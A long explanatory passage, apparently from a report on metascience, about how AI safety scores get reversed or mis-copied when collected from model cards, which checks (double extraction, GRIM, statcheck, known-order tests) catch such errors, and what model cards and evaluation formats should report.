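People use such programs despite the errors because they save work. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025) describes a program that extracted 18,127 test results for four language models in one day, for less than $500. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed about 350 hours. When people checked 40 of the records, the dataset name was right in 95%. A sample that small can miss rare errors. If 1% of records had the wrong direction, there would be a two in three chance that none of the 40 did.

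Even identifying which metrics a paper uses can be difficult. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), language models read papers about text generation, and people annotated 110 of the same papers. The models agreed with the annotators more often about whether a paper used human judges than about which automatic metrics it used.

### Reversals that became public

The clearest published reversal of an AI safety score comes from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One chart in the livestream compared how often models deceived users, so lower was better. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that the bar for GPT-5's rate on coding tasks, labelled 50.0, was shorter than the bar for OpenAI's earlier model o3, labelled 47.4.

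PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%, which fits the height of the original bar. The bars had been in the right order, but anyone who copied the printed numbers would have recorded GPT-5 as slightly more deceptive than o3, when its rate was about a third of o3's. In Google's tables, by contrast, a collector who copied only the text lost the colours that showed direction.

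Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's explanation that "people were working late and were very tired". The article describes the charts as making the model seem better than it was. The launch's chart on coding ability fits that description, since GPT-5's bar for 52.8% was taller than o3's for 69.1%, but the wrong number for deception made GPT-5 look worse.

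Viewers could spot the mistake because the bar and the label disagreed. In a plain table, 50.0 would have looked like an ordinary result.

Documented cases like this are very rare. The Future of Life Institute's definition of the virology test and HELM's "harmfulness score" are conflicting descriptions, but the scores beside them were probably right. No one seems to have published a case of a dashboard or leaderboard reversing a developer's safety score, or a measurement of how often collections record the wrong direction.

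One possible reason is that such errors really are rare. Most of the popular benchmarks in Every Eval Ever measure knowledge, reasoning or coding, so a collector who always assumed that higher is better would usually be right. That assumption fails most often for safety scores, which make up a small part of these collections. The other possibility is that reversals go unnoticed, since few scores are reported by a second source and validation checks only the form of a record.

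Researchers could estimate how often safety metrics are recorded with the wrong direction by checking 300 randomly chosen metrics against the original sources. If they found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. They would need to sample metrics rather than individual results, because one wrong setting can reverse the scores of hundreds of models.

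## Checks that catch a wrong number

The best evidence on how to catch copying errors comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have tested several checks on published papers. Most of these checks are good at finding wrong digits but much worse at finding a correct number in the wrong place or with the wrong sign.

### Double extraction

In double extraction, two people extract the same data independently and reconcile their differences. In verification, a quicker method, one person extracts the data and another checks the entries against the source. *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction* (Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues, 2006) compared the two methods on 30 medical trials. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the error rates from that comparison as 17.7% with verification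 and 14.5% with double extraction. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average and barely changed the combined results of the six meta-analyses involved. A later trial by Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods, with error rates of 15% and 16%.

Buscemi and colleagues report their gap as a relative difference of 21.7%. In the text of their review, Mathes and colleagues call the same figure a "risk difference". That term normally means a difference in percentage points, and reading the figure that way would make the gap nearly seven times too large.

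Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test with 100 postgraduate students in China. Each student extracted four numbers from each of 20 medical trials, ten on the side effects of an antibiotic and ten on infections after surgery. Afterwards, 43 pairs of students compared their entries and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

| | Before comparing | After comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials with an error | 64.7% | 44.9% |
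| Surgical trials with an error | 59.9% | 39.5% |
| Individual numbers that were wrong | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| Trials with a wrong value | 52.1% | 29.5% |
| Trials with values in the wrong group | 10.2% | 12.7% |

The pairs removed about a third of the errors, but none of those closest to an inversion, where a student had copied the right numbers into the wrong groups. Those errors rose slightly, which could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on whether the values were correct and overlooked which group each value belonged to.

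These error rates are far higher than those in published reviews, probably because the extractors were students, most of them reading in a second language. The trial is also weaker evidence on double extraction than its design suggests, because it randomized only which set of papers each student read first and had no comparison group that took a second look alone. An earlier version of the study had a blunter title, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024). In the published version, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest trying three extractors.

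A third extractor helps less if all three tend to make the same mistakes. If the students' errors had been independent, both members of a pair would have been wrong about the same number 12.4% of the time (0.352 × 0.352). Pairs who resolved every disagreement correctly would then have had at most 12.4% of their numbers wrong, but the actual figure was 22.4%. Either the partners often misread the same confusing passages, or they chose the wrong answer when they disagreed.

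Shared mistakes are especially hard to spot when the entry is a direction, such as "higher is safer". Two people who misread a number will usually write down different wrong numbers and notice the disagreement. A direction usually has only one wrong answer, so two people who both get it wrong will agree. Suppose a misleading label, such as "safety" above a count of violations, fools 40% of readers. Two independent readers will both be right 36% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, both will be wrong and their agreement will seem to confirm the error.

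### GRIM and impossible averages

Another check, the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), determines whether a published average is possible. If 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05 and can't be 3.47.

Brown and Heathers (2016) applied the GRIM test to 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 contained data the test could check. Of those, 36 had at least one impossible average, and 16 had several.

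The test also works for percentages, and the free software package scrutiny can run it. Suppose a model card gives an unsafe response rate of 37.5% on 50 prompts, which would be 18.75 prompts. Eighteen prompts would be 36% and nineteen would be 38%, so if each prompt counts once as safe or unsafe, either the rate or the sample size is wrong. Perhaps two prompts failed to run, since 18 out of 48 is exactly 37.5%.

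A percentage that looks impossible may still be correct. The developer may have run each prompt four times and counted 75 unsafe responses out of 200, or the grader may have given partial scores. A collector should therefore recheck the source rather than assume a mistake.

GRIM is most useful for small tests. With 50 prompts, only 51 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so the check would catch about 95% of wrong figures chosen at random. With 500 prompts it would catch about half. With 1,000 or more it would catch none, because every percentage with one decimal place is then possible.

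GRIM also works on real scores. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 62.8% of the 129 scenarios with thinking and in 46.5% without thinking. Both figures pass because they correspond to whole numbers of scenarios, 81 and 60. If a collector had mistakenly entered the shares of individual attempts that succeeded, which were 31.5% and 17.8%, GRIM would catch only the first. No whole number of scenarios gives 31.5%, since 40 out of 129 is 31.0% and 41 is 31.8%, but 23 out of 129 is 17.8%.

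GRIM can't detect a reversed percentage. If *k* unsafe responses out of *n* is possible, so is *n* - *k*. The reverse of 62.8% is 37.2%, or 48 of 129 scenarios, which also passes.

### statcheck and its false alarms

Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The p-value can be calculated from the other two numbers, so a free program called statcheck recalculates each p-value in an article and flags any that don't match, allowing for rounding. It also marks mismatches that move a result across 0.05, the usual limit for calling a result statistically significant.

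For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values, on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program found about 258,000 results in a little over half of the articles. Half of the articles with results had at least one p-value that didn't match the test statistic and degrees of freedom reported with it, and one in eight had a mismatch that could have changed a conclusion.

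*Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that used statcheck on submitted articles with two similar journals that did not. Across more than 7,000 articles, mismatches fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

The main complaint about statcheck is that it raises false alarms. Researchers who run many tests on the same data should often correct their p-values upwards, but the program doesn't detect these corrections. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) describes an automated report on one of Schmidt's own papers. The report flagged 18 results: 4 real mistakes and 14 false alarms. A second report had 1 real mistake and 16 false alarms. Statcheck would also have passed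 a paper that left out a necessary correction.

These reports appeared on a public website. The German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) responded that authors should be able to check and comment on the results before anyone publicly flags their papers, and that false alarms should be taken down at once.

Statcheck's developers report in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) that it detects between 85.3% and 100% of mismatches, depending on the settings. Using the same data, Schmidt calculated a detection rate of 52%, with 29 mismatches found, about 27 missed and 19 false alarms. The rates probably differ because Schmidt counted mismatches among all 1,120 results in the sample, including 435 that the program didn't recognise as results.

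Statcheck needs results to be in the standard format of the American Psychological Association and tends to miss any that aren't. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short made-up results. It missed results with a semicolon instead of a comma, square brackets instead of round ones, or an extra space. It also misses most results in tables, where developers usually put safety scores.

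Language models can largely solve the format problem. In a 2025 thesis, Pleunes used one to find the results before recalculating them and reported an accuracy of 97% to 99%, even for results in other formats.

But statcheck's calculation can't show the direction of a result. The manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, explains that the program only detects whether a set of numbers is consistent. A standard two-sided test gives the same p-value for a statistic of 2.3 as for -2.3, so a study that reported a harmful treatment as helpful could pass.

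### Language models as extractors

Researchers have also tested language models as replacements for one or both human extractors. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports that every model it tested on medical trials, when working alone, mostly copied numbers accurately but missed many of them. Task-specific instructions increased the share of data the models found by up to 15%. The paper recommends more human oversight for complex or risky data.

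Gaps in the extracted data were still common in 2026, at least with models that anyone can download. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tested six of these models, in three set-ups, on 90 papers about growing crops together. The models extracted at least some data from 41 to 86 of the papers, depending on the model and set-up.

When a person checks the data a model extracts, the results are about as good as when people do all the work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in six ongoing medical reviews. With one method, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. With the other, people did both jobs. The comparison covered 63 trials and other studies, with 9,341 pieces of data. Error rates were nearly identical, and omissions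 were the most common mistake with both methods. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose using a model as the second extractor in double extraction and having a person compare the two sets of entries. The two tools they tested scored between 88.8% and 92.2% against data extracted by two people. The tools made up seven entries, or 4% of the data.

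There is much less evidence on reversed groups and signs, and it is discouraging. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from ten sources and asked a language model to check it. They had swapped two columns and some rows, which put 40 entries in the wrong place. The model approved all 40 and gave page numbers in support. It also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates.

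*MetaRigor* (2026) describes a similar mistake by an AI agent. The agent needed the number of stroke patients who had died within 90 days of treatment, but it entered the number who had died in hospital. Those figures were in the source article, so a reader who searched for them would have found them and might have approved the entry.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) documents an error that reversed a sign. Language models wrote programs to prepare data from a long-running survey, and the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, miscoded some answers. This changed the estimated link between economic activity and income at age 32 from -£38.64 to £10.60. The program ran without warnings and the data looked plausible, so only a cell-by-cell comparison with correct data revealed the error. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced every result in the comparison exactly.

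### A checking sequence for safety scores

The five steps below are a new proposal for people who collect AI safety scores. They combine the checks above with two direct checks of whether a higher score means more or less safety. Nobody has yet tested the full sequence.

| Step | What the collector does | Inversions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Range | Checks that the score lies between the metric's minimum and maximum | Nearly all, because 3% and 97% are both possible |
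| 2. Arithmetic | Applies GRIM and recalculates averages from their parts | A single reversed percentage with nothing to add up, or a whole set reversed together |
| 3. Prose | Compares the entry with what the developer wrote about the result | Results that the developer doesn't discuss or describes ambiguously |
| 4. Known order | Checks that a model without safety training scores worse | Two safety-trained models swapped with each other |
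| 5. Second extractor | Asks someone to repeat the extraction without seeing the first entry | Misreadings that both people share |

The first two steps take little effort because a program can run them on every score. The range check goes slightly further than automatic format validation and mainly catches errors of scale, such as a score of 84 in a column of proportions. It can also catch a reversal if the collector put a minus sign in front of a score and forgot to rescale it, since an unsafe rate of -3% is impossible. It would miss that error in a table of changes, like Google's, where negative values are normal.

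Recalculating an average can expose a reversal that GRIM would miss. If a collector reversed only Grok-4's HarmBench score in the HELM Safety table, from 0.40 to 0.60, the five scores would average 0.88, not the published 0.84. Recalculating would not catch a collector who reversed all five scores and the average, because they would still match.

Reading the developer's own description takes longer, but it often settles whether a higher or lower score is better. For example, Google described a rise in unjustified refusals as a slight regression, which showed that lower was better. A sentence about the particular result is more reliable than a general phrase such as "improved performance", which can mislead. Words such as "worse" also need interpreting, since a model that does worse on a hacking test is less dangerous.

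*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses the same principle to test AI reviewers. The researchers reversed a conclusion or the direction of an effect in a manuscript but left the statements that contradicted it elsewhere in the text, so a reviewer could find the error by comparing passages. Comparing passages doesn't work when the source is consistently wrong, as in the first version of the Baltimore lung disease trial.

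### Testing the direction with a known order

The fourth step uses what the collector knows about the models rather than the wording of the card. A model without safety training should give more unsafe responses than one with it. If the table shows the model without safety training as safer, something is probably reversed.

Let *p* be the unsafe rate of a trained model and *r* the higher rate of the untrained one. If a collector has reversed the whole column, the rates become 1 - *p* and 1 - *r*, and the untrained model will always look safer. If the collector has reversed only the trained model's score, that model will look worse than the untrained one when:

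1 - *p* > *r*, or *p* + *r* < 1

If the untrained model responds unsafely 60% of the time, this test catches any single reversed score whose true value is below 40%. An untrained model with a rate of 98% would be a poor choice, because a true rate of 3% becomes 97% when reversed, which is still below 98%. The test also misses a swap between two trained models with rates of 4% and 30%, since both rates remain below 60%.

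Many collections have no score for an untrained model, but a collector can check other scores whose order is known. Safeguards should lower an attack success rate, and the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack can't fall as an attacker makes more attempts. If a collector reversed the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts by subtracting them from 100%, they would become 95.3%, 66.4% and 37%, and attacks would appear to succeed less often with more attempts.

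Whether a safety-trained model should score better than one without safety training depends on the metric. On a test of unjustified refusals, the model without safety training should do better, because it hasn't been trained to refuse. There may be no reliable order on a test of dangerous abilities, or on a metric whose best score is a specific target value. A very basic model may produce nonsense that a grader counts as harmless, so the model used for comparison should at least be able to follow instructions. The gap between the two scores must also be larger than chance could explain, so a difference between 3% and 4% on 100 prompts is too small to use.

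### Making the second extraction count

The last step is double extraction, except that the second extractor should copy the number and also write a short sentence, such as "model A gave unsafe responses to 3 of 100 prompts, fewer than model B". To write that sentence, the extractor has to check which model the number belongs to as well as the digits. The students in Zhu and colleagues' trial may have checked only the digits.

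The second extractor, especially a language model, shouldn't see the first entry. The model that approved 40 misplaced entries was checking a finished table. A model that has to find the values itself at least can't approve an entry just because it looks plausible. If models do both extractions, they should also get different instructions. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, both models received the same prompt. That makes them easier to compare, but an ambiguous phrase could mislead both.

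Repeating every extraction would take too much work for a collection with hundreds of thousands of results. Mathes and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and suggest concentrating on the data that determine a review's conclusions. For safety scores, that would mean checking the scores that decide the top places in a ranking, and each metric's direction, unit and range, which a collector often stores only once.

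Some inversions appear only after extraction, when a program averages or sorts the scores. Collectors should therefore repeat the known-order test on the finished ranking, so that they notice before readers do if an untrained model comes first for harmlessness.

A failed check is a reason to investigate a score, not to delete it. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes how researchers used statcheck and GRIM to screen a meta-analysis of eight studies. When they removed the four studies with a flagged number, the combined effect rose from 0.22 to 0.55. It rose that much because three of the four had found effects in the opposite direction, yet nobody had shown that those findings were wrong. Deleting flagged scores from a safety dashboard could similarly remove a model's worst results and raise its average.

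Collectors can measure how well their checks work by planting errors, as researchers have done with language models. For example, they could reverse 30 scores in a private copy of their table and give it to the people or programs that normally check it. If the checkers found all 30, the collector could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. The planted errors should also include swapped models and misleading labels, because a checker who is good at finding one kind of error may miss others.

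## What a model card would have to report

Many of these checks would be quicker, and some unnecessary, if developers reported a few more facts beside each score. Researchers have drawn up several lists of what to report, but most leave out whether a higher score means a safer model.

### The first model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages to accompany a released model. The paper's section on metrics covers which performance measures the developer reports and why it chose them, which decision thresholds it used, and how it estimated the uncertainty of the results. The section doesn't cover whether a higher score is better, the range of possible scores, or their units.

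The omission probably did little harm at the time, because the names of the metrics usually made clear whether higher or lower was better. One of the paper's two sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, reports error rates such as the false positive rate, where lower is obviously better. The other, for a program that detects toxic comments, reports pinned AUC, which measures how well the program separates toxic comments from harmless ones. A specialist would know that higher is better. A name like "text safety" is less helpful, since it could mean a count of safe responses or of unsafe ones.

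Mitchell and colleagues considered that different people may care about different errors. A surveillance operator wants a system that rarely misses a target, while the people under surveillance want one that rarely flags the wrong person. They recommend reporting every error rate and explaining which ones the developer prioritised. A chatbot's model card that followed this advice would report how often the chatbot refuses harmful requests alongside how often it refuses harmless ones.

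Eight years later, the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has nearly the same three headings under metrics: performance measures, decision thresholds and variation. A language model filling in the template would not be told to find out whether a higher score is better or worse.

Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

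### Every Eval Ever's format, field by field

Every Eval Ever comes closest to a full description of a score. Batzner and colleagues designed its format with detailed feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. They included a field only if some existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to supply it in future. These are the fields that matter most for safety scores:

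| Field | What it holds | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | "lower_is_better", true or false | Unknown, or best in the middle |
| Score type | Binary, continuous or levels | Whether the metric measures harm or ability |
| Range | Minimum and maximum | A metric without a maximum |
| Unit (optional) | For example, "proportion" | What the proportion is a share of |
| Uncertainty (optional) | Standard error, confidence interval, sample size | Errors that affect every answer alike |
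| Evaluator | First party, third party, collaborative or other | Whether the evaluator also built the test |

Direction is the only metric property that every record must include. The February 2026 version of the format also requires a minimum and a maximum for continuous metrics. This works for an unsafe rate but not for perplexity, which has no upper limit.

Ratings such as low, medium and high, stored as 1, 2 and 3, create a different problem because contributors can store an unknown rating as -1. If the ratings measure risk, a program that sorted them without checking for -1 would rank the models with unknown risk as the safest.

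The evaluator field is harder to fill in than it looks. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments on the format and none resolved. One reviewer asks why the field covers only the evaluator's relationship to the model and not to the test. A company that wrote both the test and the model's training data would have an advantage that "first party" or "third party" doesn't capture. Another open issue is how to classify scores from LLM Stats, a site that republishes results from many sources. A proposed fix would classify each score by who produced it, not by who republished it. Otherwise, a developer's own score could look like independent confirmation.

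Another reviewer points out that composite scores aren't labeled as composites. The "mean win rate" from one HELM leaderboard has the same structure as the individual benchmark results, so the reviewer's program can only separate them by guesswork.

### Why a valid record can be wrong

The automatic validation described earlier checks only a record's form. It also confirms that any companion files exist and warns about likely duplicates.

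In an invented example, two records give the same unsafe response rate of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, but "lower_is_better" is true in one and false in the other. The first record describes a very safe model and the second describes one of the worst possible. Both can pass a check of their form because both are well formed. Such a check can't show which is correct, because that depends on what the 0.03 counts, which is stated in another document.

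Making the field compulsory may encourage guessing. A contributor who copies a score from a paper that doesn't state its direction still has to choose true or false. Programs that convert scores also have to fill in the field. The converter for lm-evaluation-harness reads the direction from that software's settings, but Batzner and colleagues don't mention where the converters for HELM and Inspect get it. If a program wrote "false" whenever the direction was missing, it would be right for nearly every test of knowledge but wrong for every harm rate.

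When a contributor doesn't know a setting such as the temperature, the format lets them leave it out, and readers can see that it is missing. The format needs a similar way to show that a score's direction is unknown.

A model card also needs a way to describe metrics whose best score is a target value rather than the highest or lowest possible. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, a score of 50 means no systematic preference for stereotypes. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 62. The model with 40 ranks first if "lower_is_better" is set to true, and the model with 62 ranks first if it is set to false, so the model with 50 ranks second either way, even though its score is the best.

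Replacing the yes-or-no field with the metric's best value would solve this. That value is 0 for an unsafe response rate, 100 for refusals of harmful requests and 50 for CrowS-Pairs. A program could then orient all three with the formula given earlier for target-valued metrics. For a metric without a maximum, it could still rank scores by distance from the best value but not convert them to a fixed scale.

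For tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, where a high score can be either welcome or worrying, a developer should leave the best value blank and explain what a higher score means.

### Other reporting frameworks

Evaluation Cards, the website built by Reuel and colleagues, takes its scores and their direction from Every Eval Ever, so it repeats any mistakes there. It adds a more exact label by placing each score in the hierarchy of composites, benchmarks and subsets described earlier. For example, it shows that a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

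Reuel and colleagues based their framework on 730 recommendations from 52 papers, but they don't require anyone to follow all of them. They left out decisions that rarely appear in published documents, such as how a developer ran its pilot tests, because requiring people to report them would discourage people from taking part. They note that earlier checklists asked people to fill in the same information repeatedly and never became widely used.

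*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, with 28 criteria for reporting how well a model did on benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing for leaving it out. Only information in the model card counts, even if the benchmark's paper has the missing details. This helps collectors, who often have only the card.

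STREAM is especially thorough about variants. Its criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards that were running, the number of questions, the number of runs and how the grader worked. It has no separate criterion for direction, but for full credit a developer must state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent. In one sample text, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, and a higher score calls for more testing. A reader can learn both the direction and what counts as a worrying score from that text.

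Two months after STREAM appeared, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against it. All three cards predate the standard, so their gaps don't show that developers ignored it. On each developer's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one card, so developers could improve their reporting a lot by copying each other's habits. No card included an example question or fully described the methods used to bring out the model's abilities.

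One of their examples shows how a missing variant could reverse a comparison. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves problems with laboratory experiments. OpenAI gave its models questions where they had to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. A collector who had o1's score from the easier format and o3's from the harder one would conclude that the newer model knew much less about virology, when it knew more.

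Even specialists sometimes have to compare scores from different test formats. To put Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in context, Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's chart, but the experts had taken the virology test in its hard format and the model had taken it in the easy one. The caption explains this, but a program that copied only the bars would omit that explanation.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes 27 questions about a test as a whole rather than a single score. They cover who made the test, what it measures, how many items it has, who or what judges the responses, and its known weaknesses. Since the test is the same for every model, many model cards can point to one factsheet.

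Their three sample factsheets don't include whether higher scores are better or what range the scores can take, although a factsheet would be a natural place for both. The one for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, mentions that people reach an accuracy of 94.9%. But many papers report ImageNet results as error rates, so a collector who took only the test's name from the factsheet could not tell whether 5% was a very good error rate or a very bad accuracy.

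Hugging Face's Community Evals requires little in its score format but, unlike the others, uses a badge to show whether a score came from the model's author, came from someone else or has been independently verified. According to the EvalEval Coalition, however, authors can hide other people's results from their own model's page. The scores shown may therefore be a flattering selection.

| Framework | Direction | Scale | Denominator | Variant |
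|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model card | No | No | Description of the test data | Model version, decision threshold |
| Every Eval Ever | Required, true or false | Range, optional unit | Optional sample size | Optional settings and grader |
| Evaluation Cards | From Every Eval Ever | From Every Eval Ever | From Every Eval Ever | Settings, with a warning if any are missing |
| STREAM | Implied by score ranges | Scoring method | Number of questions | Model version, safeguards, runs, grader |
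| Eval Factsheets | Not in the samples | Not in the samples | Size of the test | Procedure and judge |
| Community Evals | No | No | Name of the dataset | Optional notes |

The denominator is the column the frameworks cover least well. Several include the number of questions, but to interpret a hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a reader also needs to know that the rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In Every Eval Ever, a contributor could put that in the free-text description of the test, where a program might not look for it.

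### What regulators require

California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify how to present a score, so a table of unlabelled numbers could satisfy it. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, which would probably cover an honest labelling mistake.

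The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluation results, along with the criteria and metrics behind them. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the samples included their grades, a reader could quickly tell a score's direction by checking whether a refusal had earned a 1 or a 0. But signatories publish only a summary of their reports, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce a risk, so most collectors will never see the samples.

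In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. Guidance of this kind is voluntary.

Regulators therefore have some power to make developers publish results, but much less to make them publish results that somebody else can safely copy.

### A minimum record for one score

The record below is a new proposal that combines the most useful parts of these frameworks. The second column fills it in for Model A, the invented model with an unsafe response rate of 3%. The third uses the text safety row from the February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

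| Entry | Model A (invented) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, text safety |
|---|---|---|
| Score and unit | 3% | Unknown. The card has only the change from Gemini 3 Pro, +0.10% |
| Best value | 0% | Indicated only by colour |
| Possible range | 0% to 100% | Not stated |
| Meaning of a higher score | More unsafe responses | Not stated for this row |
| What was counted, out of how many | 3 unsafe responses to 100 prompts | Breaches of Google's content policies. Number of prompts unknown |
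| Test and version | SimpleSafetyTests, 2023 | Internal test, version unknown |
| Model version | March release | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Settings and safeguards | No safety instructions | Unknown |
| Attempts | One response per prompt | Unknown |
| Grader | Trained annotators | An automated grader, not named |
| Who ran the test, and when | The developer, in March | Google DeepMind, date unknown |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 1.7 points | Unknown, though the card warns that results vary |
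| Corrections | None | None listed |

Google presumably has nearly all of this information, and the gaps don't mean that it tested the model badly. It could publish the number of prompts without revealing the prompts themselves. Its newer cards would fill in one more line, because they state the direction in words.

The record includes both the best value and the meaning of a higher score so that each can be checked against the other. If the best value is 0 but the sentence next to it reads "a higher score means a safer model", one of them must be wrong. A person would notice the contradiction, and a program could be written to detect it. Every Eval Ever's single true-or-false field can't be checked this way. Because the same misunderstanding could make both entries wrong, the record also includes the raw count, such as "3 unsafe responses to 100 prompts", which is hard to read backwards.

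A collector can also use the count to recalculate the percentage, work out the standard error and choose a different denominator. If a developer has room for only one thing beside a score, the count is the best choice.

The same record works for metrics whose best value is a target between the highest and lowest scores. For CrowS-Pairs, the developer would list a best value of 50 and a range of 0 to 100, and explain in the sentence that scores above 50 mean a preference for stereotypes and scores below 50 mean a preference against them. For o3's 59% on the virology test, the developer would leave the best value blank and explain that a higher score means more skill at solving laboratory problems. It would also specify the format with one correct answer in the entry for the test version, and add the score at which it would start to worry.

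A table that reports changes needs two records, one for each model, even when the change is only a tenth of a point. A collector can calculate the change from the two scores but can't recover either score from the change alone.

### A history of corrections

Developers sometimes have to change a published score, as OpenAI did when it found that it had run some of GPT-6 Astra's health tests with the wrong configuration. A record should keep the earlier value, the date of the change and the reason for it, so that anyone who copied the old figure can find out. For GPT-5's deception rate on coding tasks, the entry could read: "50.0% in the launch video of 7 August 2025, corrected to 16.5% because the chart had the wrong number."

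Every Eval Ever has rules for correcting and disputing scores, though nobody had disputed a contribution when Batzner and colleagues wrote them. Contributors correct a score by adding a new record instead of overwriting the old one, and the two records link to each other. If the original should never have been included, maintainers label it as retracted and briefly explain why. They can also label a record as disputed, for example if a developer complains that a leaderboard used outdated testing software. The old versions stay in the collection so that people can still reproduce studies that used them.

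Correcting a score's direction would take more work. Each model's record contains its own copy of the metric's direction, and MMLU-Pro alone has more than 4,500 results. If the direction were wrong throughout, somebody would have to replace thousands of records. Storing it once, in a shared definition of the metric, would reduce that to one correction. However, a mistake in that definition could reverse every score that relies on it, so it would need more careful checking than anything else in the collection.

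Copies in other places are harder to update. When a contributor sends a score from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face, the copy includes a link to the original record. A reader who follows it may find a correction, but the number on the model's page stays the same. If the contributor reruns the program with the corrected score, it reports a conflict with the old one, according to the EvalEval Coalition, and a person has to resolve it. A score copied into a slide or a news article may have no link at all.

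### Whether developers would fill it in

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies often test models and write up the results under intense commercial pressure, which leaves little time for detailed reporting. They tried to keep their standard light by asking for information a careful tester would already have, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. If details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead.

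The minimum record has 13 entries per row, or 65 for a five-row safety table, but most of them repeat. The model version, settings, attempts, grader and tester are usually the same for every row, so a developer can print them once above the table. The best value, range, meaning and test version describe the test and carry over from one card to the next. Apart from corrections, only the score, count and uncertainty remain for each row. A new model would need about 20 fresh entries, and software could fill in most of them. Someone would still have to reread the entries that carry over. Google's footnote on tone, for example, was out of date when the company reused it.

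It is less clear that developers would follow a voluntary standard. Medicine has the longest experience with such standards. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, dates from 1996, and many journals have endorsed it. The Cochrane review *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) covered 50 evaluations of the checklist's effect. It compared endorsing journals with non-endorsing ones on 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25, but the difference was statistically significant for only five.

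The largest gap was in how many trial reports properly explained how researchers kept the next patient's group secret from the staff enrolling patients. In journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist, 45% did, compared with 22% in other journals. This is encouraging, but most reports in endorsing journals still lacked a proper explanation. Better journals may also have been more likely to endorse the checklist, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences between journals.

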